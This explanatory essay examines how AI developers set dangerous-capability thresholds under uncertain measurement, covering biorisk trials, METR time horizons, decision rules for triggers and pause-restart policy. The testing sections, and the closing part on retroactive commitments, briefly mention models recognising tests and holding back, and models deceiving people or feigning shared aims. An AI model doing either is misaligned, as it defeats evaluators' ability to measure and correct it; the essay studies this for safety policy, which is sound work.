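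Anthropic decided that an uplift of 2.53 was too close to its 2.8 mark to rule the threshold out, although a literal reading of the mark would have allowed it to. The error margins support that decision. The uplift would be about 1.7 if the internet group's true average was 38 percent, the top of its range, and about 5.3 if it was 12 percent, the bottom. The uncertainty in one small group is therefore enough to move the result from well below the lower mark to above the upper one.

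Another problem was that the upper mark could not be reached. Nobody can score more than 100 percent, so with a control group average of 25 percent, the highest possible uplift was 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if that means a gap of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore show that the model was below the threshold or be inconclusive, but it could not show that the model had crossed it.

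The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Mark set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, over five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the mark, like the previous model |
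| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Getting round DNA-synthesis screening | Complete a full design for at least one pathogen | Not reached |
| Questioning by biosecurity experts | None | More risk at some stages, but still critical errors |

The model scored above the threshold on one virology task and in the intermediate range on the other. On the weapons questions, it scored far below the threshold and slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results, and it is hard to see what a good one would look like.

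Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, but could not rule it out. It could rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It also says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers (separate AI models that watch conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related material), rewards for people who found ways past them, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls this an early and cautious step, which the company might reverse if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. But the same announcement says that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below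 the threshold, so on that wording, doubt was enough to trigger the requirement.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the worry as "uplifting a novice terrorist" and said the company was not sure it could rule this out.

Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it tested at the same time. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, and it scored 55 and 64 percent on the two virology tasks. Both virology scores fall in the middle zone, where Anthropic's procedure called for additional evaluation. The company noted that these scores were too low to rule the threshold in, and that experts had found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision may well have been right, but the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, and Anthropic was still planning further tests.

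### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini Deep Think, summer 2025

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for a user. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold in biology (meaningful help to a novice), but was treating it as High as a precaution.

On OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, ChatGPT Agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, according to the commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. OpenAI had argued that those earlier models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. With ChatGPT Agent, its argument depended for the first time on the safeguards. The scores alone would not have led an outsider to expect this change. There are reasonable explanations for treating similar scores differently. A model that can carry out long tasks on a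 computer might help a novice in ways that the tests don't capture, and the case for precaution gets stronger as evidence accumulates that the tests are too easy. But only OpenAI could apply these explanations, and the threshold did not include them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging possibly unsafe ones for expert review. An OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", but accepted that nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice. The doubt remained in August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model, contained almost the same sentence about definitive evidence.

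On 1 August, Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for hard reasoning problems. The model differed enough from earlier ones to prompt a full safety review, summarised in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported the review's finding that Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for the first level of weapons uplift, which concerns significant help to people with few resources. The alert threshold is an early warning in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which was then in force.

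That finding is doubly uncertain, because an alert means that a model might soon be dangerous, and Google could say only that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold. Developers still have to determine whether a model has reached an early-warning threshold, and their tests are no more precise at that lower level. Google released the model despite the finding.

### Tests that models already pass

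The virology questions in the table above come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which was developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is used by several leading developers. Anthropic set its pass mark at the average score of human experts. Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that mark, yet Anthropic had judged it to be well below the weapons threshold. A pass by Opus 4 could therefore only be weak evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to show useful differences between them.

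By 2026 models had saturated many of the harder tests too. Anthropic's policy now had separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with novel ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in April, had probably crossed the first, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on the system card. Anthropic still concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe was low, but it had to rely on judgement because the model had saturated so many of the concrete tests. The assessment for known weapons had gone from "cannot rule out" to "likely" in about eleven months, over several generations of models.

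Doubt then arose about the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, Anthropic asked whether the model could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that this conclusion depended heavily on tests that people have to run. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May.

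Human-run tests are harder to saturate and measure something closer to what the threshold describes. But they are slow, involve few people, and are hard for outsiders to repeat. By February 2026, Anthropic had fallen back on a survey of 16 of its own researchers for its AI research threshold.

### From a written plan to a laboratory

Even an excellent plan still has to work in a laboratory. Anthropic wrote of its Opus 4 trial that text-based studies are much weaker proxies for a real attempt, which would also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to put into words). Experts the company surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. Despite its limits, the trial was among the better evidence available. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers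 in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported any trial of this kind with human participants.

Better scores show that one model is probably more capable than another, but Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally* (August 2026) that they usually show little more. A small improvement on a benchmark might correspond to a huge gain in real ability or to almost none. A threshold marks a particular amount of ability, so ranking models correctly does not show whether any of them has crossed it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how the company had got from its test results to its conclusion about weapons in the Opus 4 decision.

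Anthropic first tried a laboratory experiment in 2024. Eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well. If beginners can manage the procedures without the model, it has little room to help, and the need for tacit knowledge may not be much of a safeguard either.

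Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, alongside Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

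For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

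Few people in either group succeeded, only four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Those results alone would suggest that the models made no difference, but the AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a gap just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

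The main comparison had little statistical power because there were only nine successes in total. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimated a roughly 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the study would probably have missed even a substantial effect.

The upper end of the range, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable. This doesn't rule out, even in retrospect, that the models of mid-2025 had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's figure compares marks for a written plan, while 2.62 compares the chance of completing a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's.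 But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might become much better at it.

Timing limited what the trial could settle. It began on 26 June 2025, a month after the release of Opus 4, one of the models studied, and GPT-5 came out before the trial ended. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The result might have informed the decision about Opus 4, but it arrived roughly nine months late and could not simply be applied to the newer model.

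### How hard the testers try

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. It also admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for, because it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods.

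Opus 4 is a less obvious example. To measure the model's full ability, Anthropic tested versions that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. But on one of the virology tasks, the finished models did better even with their refusal training, so testing only the other versions would have understated the model's ability.

When the test involves people, their skill with AI matters as well. In the wet-lab trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have helped. It is unclear whether the threshold should refer to the help a typical novice gets from a model or the help a novice practised in using AI could get.

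Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case a reassuring result may be poor evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

### Statistical error at the top of the range

Software work is easier to measure than weapons work because testers can run the real task and score it automatically. Even so, the best-known measurement, METR's estimate of a model's "time horizon", has become very uncertain for the most capable models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model would complete with a given probability. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It might finish them in minutes, and it could not necessarily work unsupervised for two hours.

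METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how often it succeeds at each. It then fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

In May 2026, METR published an estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a safety policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result would have been compatible with a model far below or far above it. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Alexander Barry pointed out in a forum comment that the version METR tested also seems to have been less capable than the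 one Anthropic announced in April.

The most capable models are hard to measure because they fail too few of the available tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, which requires enough tasks longer than that. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's expanded set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take humans eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks, so its estimate depended largely on a few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for that model as 5 to 66 hours and reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy.

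With so few hard tasks, minor choices in the analysis greatly affect the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines several of these choices for Opus 4.6, whose headline time horizon was about 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, lowered the estimate to a little over 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them.

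Another check counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. The estimate for day-long tasks therefore depended partly on mistakes on tasks that take a few minutes.

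Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which would inflate the results for the strongest models.

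Longer tasks would help, but they would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, and models might master the tasks before the set was ready. The researcher expects that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

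### Does the doubt matter if companies act on it?

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was rewriting its policy partly because preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had looked to the wet-lab trial for better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

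Uncertainty about a threshold may do little harm if developers act as though the model has crossed it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praises OpenAI's decision to do so for ChatGPT Agent as a practice for others to follow. The burden seems to have been manageable. Anthropic reports that meeting ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost and led to better classifiers. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, the precaution used some extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions. This approach is a good answer to the uncertainty when the aim is to protect one company's model against misuse.

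Anthropic had also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other developers and governments to act, and it objects that a precaution does not supply that evidence. Anthropic wrote that internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. If the company says only that it could not rule out a danger, a competitor can answer that it could not demonstrate one. Anthropic was defending a change to its own commitments when it wrote this, so it had a motive to emphasise how little the thresholds could achieve, but the wet-lab results support its argument. A government official who read that 5.2 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 6.6 percent without it would have little reason to impose costly rules on an industry.

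The reply also depends on the precaution being practical. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each acted as though a model had crossed the threshold by releasing it with more protection. At higher levels, the safeguards may not exist. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from governments. A developer that cannot add the safeguard would have to withhold the model or stop training, which would be much harder to do on a suspicion.

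A developer whose policy is to act when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold must still decide how much doubt is enough to act on, because there is some doubt about every capable model. Anthropic, for example, did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, even though the model's virology scores were too high to rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

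## How should a trigger be set when measurements are uncertain?

A developer should decide how much doubt is enough to act on by comparing the harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would be far worse than delaying a harmless one, the developer should act even when it thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let F be the loss from a false trigger, which is how much worse things turn out if the developer acts on a model that has not crossed the threshold than if it leaves that model alone. For a pause, F would include lost revenue, idle staff and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Let M be the loss from a missed trigger, which is how much worse things turn out if the developer does not act on a model that has crossed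 the threshold than if it does. F and M need the same units, but only their ratio matters.

Acting is a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Leaving the model alone is a mistake only if it has crossed, so the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act once p passes 50 percent. If a missed trigger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent.

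Medicine has long used this reasoning. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of a tumour that may be malignant, where the usual advice is to choose the more extensive operation once the chance of cancer reaches 10 percent. A surgeon who follows that advice accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. At a 5 percent threshold, the figure would be 19. A false positive can also be the worse error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to the order in which hospitals are offered donated kidneys. In its main results, a false positive counts as twice as bad as a false negative, so the probability has to reach two-thirds.

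Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives an equivalent rule under which a developer releases an AI model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most F/M.

The formula does not specify whose losses to include. A company bears most of F itself, while most of M would fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore act too late, even if it estimates p perfectly.

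### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a policy sets its capability threshold at 50 points, and the developer's tests put a new model at 45, with a standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of 5. The threshold is therefore one standard error above the estimate. If the uncertainty about the model's true ability follows a normal distribution centred on 45, there is about a 16 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

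A rule that used only the best estimate would not trigger at 45, because the threshold is 50. It would also not trigger at 49.9, when the chance of a crossing is almost even. In effect, such a rule treats missing a real crossing and triggering without one as equally bad.

Suppose instead that M is 19 times F, so the developer should act once the probability reaches 5 percent. At 16 percent, not acting has an expected loss of about 3F, while acting has an expected loss of 0.84F. The developer should therefore act, even though the model is probably below the threshold.

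The trigger should be the estimate at which the chance of a crossing is exactly 5 percent. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of the area lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre, so the trigger is 50 − (1.645 × 5), or about 41.8 points.

A trigger of 41.8 is right only on the day of the test. If the model's ability grows by 2 points a month and the next test is three months away, the model will gain 6 points between tests. A model that measured just under 41.8 would then have about a one-in-three chance of having crossed the threshold by the next test. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the developer has to lower the trigger by 6 points, to about 35.8. The safety buffer is then 14.2 points, with 8.2 for measurement error and 6 for growth.

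| Version of the example | Trigger with no growth | Trigger with three months' growth |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 41.8 | 35.8 |
| M is 9 times F | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| M is 99 times F | 38.4 | 32.4 |
| Standard error of 2.5 | 45.9 | 39.9 |
| Standard error of 10 | 33.6 | 27.6 |

Two people who disagree about whether a missed trigger is 9 or 99 times as bad as a false one would set their triggers only about 5 points apart. Doubling the standard error moves the trigger by 8 points. So a developer can set a sensible trigger without a precise estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, but it has to know how precise its tests are.

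The normal distribution is assumed for convenience, and the result depends on its tail, which is the hardest part to check. Real measurements can be much more lopsided. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true value can lie far above the estimate, a buffer calculated from a normal distribution will be too small.

A standard error also leaves out any mistake that pushes every score in the same direction. If poor elicitation makes all the scores 5 points too low, a measured score of 45 should be 50, and the chance of a crossing is 50 percent instead of 16 percent. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explores a related problem with a mathematical model in which the tests' detection rate drops to 0.1 beyond a certain level of danger, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to build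 harder tests. The tests then underestimate ability and become less likely to detect a crossing. Evaluators could not identify the problem from the scores alone, because the scores would just stop rising.

### Combining several tests

Developers usually run several tests, but their policies rarely explain how to combine the results, and the choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which gives a false alarm for 5 percent of models below the threshold and catches 80 percent of models above it. Assume for now that the tests are independent, so an error on one does not make an error on another more likely.

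If the developer acts on any positive result, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. If it waits for all five tests to be positive, it catches only 0.8^5 of real crossings, or about 33 percent.

| The developer acts if | False alarms | Real crossings caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test is positive | 23% | over 99.9% |
| At least two are positive | 2.3% | 99% |
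| At least three are positive | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five are positive | under 0.0001% | 33% |

The best of these rules is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose M is again 19 times F, and the developer thought before testing that there was a 16 percent chance of a crossing. Acting on two positives then has an expected loss of about 0.04F, compared with about 0.2F for either acting on one or waiting for three, and about 2F for waiting for all five.

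A developer can unintentionally require several positive results before a trigger fires. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for tests of increasing difficulty, with later tests run only if earlier ones showed warning signs. This saves work, but a dangerous model is caught only if it sets off every stage. If two independent stages each catch 80 percent of threshold crossings, together they catch 64 percent. The early test therefore needs to miss almost no crossings, even if it produces many false alarms for the later tests to rule out.

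The five tests are unlikely to be independent, because the same team gives them all to the same model, often with the same prompts and tools. If the team fails to draw out the model's ability, every score will be too low. A model that recognises tests and holds back may do so on all of them. In the extreme case, where the five tests always agree, they amount to a single test that has a 5 percent false alarm rate and catches 80 percent of crossings, whichever rule the developer uses. A developer that used the two-positive rule and assumed independence would then believe it was missing fewer than one crossing in a hundred when it was missing one in five.

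Questions within a test overlap too, since test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the average number in each group of similar questions, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand questions carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. A standard error that treated all thousand as independent would be too small, and so would the buffer.

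### Safety buffers and the time between tests

The buffer in Anthropic's first policy had the same two parts as the one in the worked example. It was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, and growth between tests could use up a factor of four. The remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover both further training during the tests and any error in their results, which is a thin margin for measurements as rough as Anthropic's.

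Anthropic also could not show that its tests had the sixfold buffer. To show that a test triggers at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, a developer has to know how scores rise with effective compute and where the danger begins, and nobody had yet observed a model at the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and said it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. In terms of the worked example, it had a figure for growth but no standard error. Anthropic thought this approach posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

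Under the policy that Anthropic adopted that month, the company had to assess whether a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold and informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise its scores before the next round. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, which is why it protected Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. This burden of proof is appropriate when M is much larger than F. But the policy gave no figure for "sufficiently", which corresponds to the 5 percent in the example.

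The 2024 policy let the officer responsible for it allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the stronger safeguards were in place if a model was only just below a threshold. This provision deserves wider use. More frequent testing has a similar effect. In the worked example, testing again after one month instead of three would raise the trigger from 35.8 to 39.8, which would reduce false triggers without adding risk.

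Anthropic, by contrast, made its scheduled tests less frequent. Its 2023 policy required tests after each fourfold increase and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. After one round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

In the worked example, lengthening the interval from three months to six would lower the trigger from 35.8 to 29.8. To keep it at 35.8, the developer would have to cut the standard error from 5 points to about 1.35, which would be hard to do in three extra months. The longer interval is easier to justify if rushed testing makes every score too low, because extra time that removed a 6-point shortfall would offset the additional growth. Anthropic also kept the fourfold limit, so the longer interval did not allow six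 months of unchecked scaling. Its argument for the change is reasonable but depends on how much ability its rushed tests had been missing, and the company published no estimate of that.

A fixed interval becomes less safe if progress speeds up. At 4 points a month, a model in the example would gain 12 points in three months and use up most of its 14.2-point buffer. This is a particular problem for AI research thresholds, because a model that crosses one may itself speed up progress. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a general risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. The 30 days do not include the time the company takes to make that determination.

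When tests for a dangerous capability are slow or difficult, an early-warning threshold on an easier task can help. Anthropic's 2024 policy treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research, and a model below the checkpoint needed no further testing for the main threshold. The 2026 policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may again be sensible, with lighter safeguards. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that standards bodies define a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, to replace the loosely worded thresholds that each company now writes for itself. Common definitions would remove much of the argument over wording and let outsiders compare companies' results. However, even a precise measurement of a precursor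 gives a developer a poor buffer if nobody knows whether the dangerous ability will follow in two months or two years.

### Setting the limit on risk instead of ability

The harm a model will do depends on its abilities, but also on who can use it, how many of those people want to cause a catastrophe, and how well the safeguards work. A risk threshold accounts for all of these by limiting the probability of a given amount of harm.

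*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrates such limits with the example of a company that places a model in its ASL-4 category if the risk before safeguards exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. IAPS tentatively suggests setting the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, or 1 in a million a year in this case.

One advantage is that nobody has to give a yes-or-no answer about ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 5 percent chance of having crossed a capability threshold, and that a model above the threshold would add 1 in 500 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which a developer can compare with its limit. The second number is the problem, because if it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the added risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1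 in 1,000, and a developer that wanted to release the model could defend a figure at the low end.

A trigger can be based on a model's training compute, its capabilities, or the risk it poses. Each of these is more closely tied to harm than the one before, but harder to measure. Aviation regulators can cap the risk of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* points out that AI lacks both the records and the understanding, and prefers capability thresholds for now as a compromise. Developers can measure training compute with very little error, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter.

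Koessler and colleagues recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about real models. This seems the best available arrangement. The risk estimate is just as shaky as before, but the company makes it in advance and can expose it to criticism, instead of producing it in the week before a release. The decision rule also needs such an estimate, since M depends on how much harm a model could do. However, Schuett and colleagues say in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which gathered the views of 166 experts in 2024, that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

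### Why a restart needs its own level

Ending a pause as soon as a model's score falls back below the trigger risks acting on measurement error, because a model does not lose ability during a pause. If a model in the worked example has a true ability of exactly 35.8, the level of the trigger, each retest has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that could retest three times and resume after any one score below the trigger would have about an 88 percent chance of resuming, although the model had not changed.

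A better rule uses all the results. Suppose the first test gave 45 and a retest gives 35. The retest alone would let the developer resume, because it is just below the trigger. The average of the two tests is 40, with a standard error of about 3.5 if their errors are independent. The smaller error allows a higher trigger of about 38.2 points, but the average is still above it, so the pause continues.

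The developer can also resume training after adding safeguards that make the model less dangerous. If the safeguards reduced M from 19 times F to 4 times F, the developer would need to act only when the chance of a crossing reached 20 percent, and the trigger for the average of two tests would rise from 38.2 to about 41. The developer could then resume training the model that averaged 40. This calculation depends on how well the safeguards work, so the restart condition should specify a standard for them, such as how long they must withstand a team of experts trying to break them.

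Anthropic's policies have used both routes. Under the 2023 version, one way to resume training was to find that the test had been too conservative, meaning that it had gone off with more than the intended sixfold buffer. A year later, Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict the size of this buffer, so it would have struggled to apply this condition. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and would resume only once that security was in place and it had established that the security was sufficient for the new model. The safeguards for public release did not have to be ready, because they protect against a different danger.

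The case for committing in advance applies to the restart level too, because the cost of a pause grows every week.

### Would people ignore a cautious trigger?

A trigger at 5 percent will produce many false alarms, because 19 out of 20 models that only just reach it will not have crossed the threshold. Surgeons accept similar odds because they follow up their patients and see the cancers they caught. An AI company that paused five times and found nothing might conclude that the rule was useless, and its managers would start to overrule it or rewrite it. The public would then be better protected by a looser trigger that the company obeyed.

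The decision rule can account for this by adding the loss of future protection to F. Suppose each false trigger weakens the policy enough to add a loss of 5F. The total loss from a false trigger becomes 6F, the developer should act at 24 percent instead of 5 percent, and the trigger before any allowance for growth rises from 41.8 to 46.5. However, this means that managers strengthen the case for relaxing the policy by being more willing to abandon it. An outside body that could hold the company to its rule would prevent most of the loss of future protection.

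Weak tests make the problem worse, since a cautious trigger may go off for every model, dangerous or not. Kaur considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that initially thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. The test is a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the regulator wants to distinguish an unsafe model from an acceptable one that gives such answers half as often. If the unsafe model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to clear a model. If it gives them 0.01 percent of the time, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items. For rare harms, then, even a perfect score on any of those suites would leave the trigger on, and staff could not tell from the trigger whether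 the model was dangerous.

Raising the trigger would stop the alarms without making anyone safer. Kaur's analysis supports using tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. In one illustrative case, a team of skilled attackers would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a harm that an unsafe model produces once in a thousand answers. To check the 90 percent figure, the developer would have to try the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability.

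Companies can also reduce the disruption from false alarms by testing a model more closely before they pause. Testing is far less disruptive than a pause, so it makes sense to start it at a much lower probability, and to pause only if the new results fail to bring that probability down. This is a good design as long as the pause has its own trigger level and deadline. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing while the model stayed in use.

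The record so far only partly supports the fear that false alarms will lead developers to abandon a cautious rule. Anthropic did abandon its commitment to pause, which had lasted from 2023 until the February 2026 rewrite described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But no string of needless pauses preceded that change, and the company's best-known precautionary decision, on Claude Opus 4, led to safeguards that it found manageable.

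Smaller revisions may be a more realistic worry. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in its policy, although on one reading the policy required it to change the text first. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, and may well have been right, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell the change from a weakening of the trigger. A company could settle the question by running the old and new tests side by side, and applying any new trigger only to the next model, so that nobody could change the rule to release the model that had set it off.

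### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some critics see the opposite danger, that developers have become used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which a company would act as though it had made its commitments several years ago. In 2020, for instance, a cautious developer might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, so on this view companies should pause now. The pause would last at least until AI safety researchers agreed on the necessary protections and companies had fully implemented them. Doubt about whether a model had met the old condition would not excuse a company from pausing, because the commitment was meant to address systems that might be dangerous.

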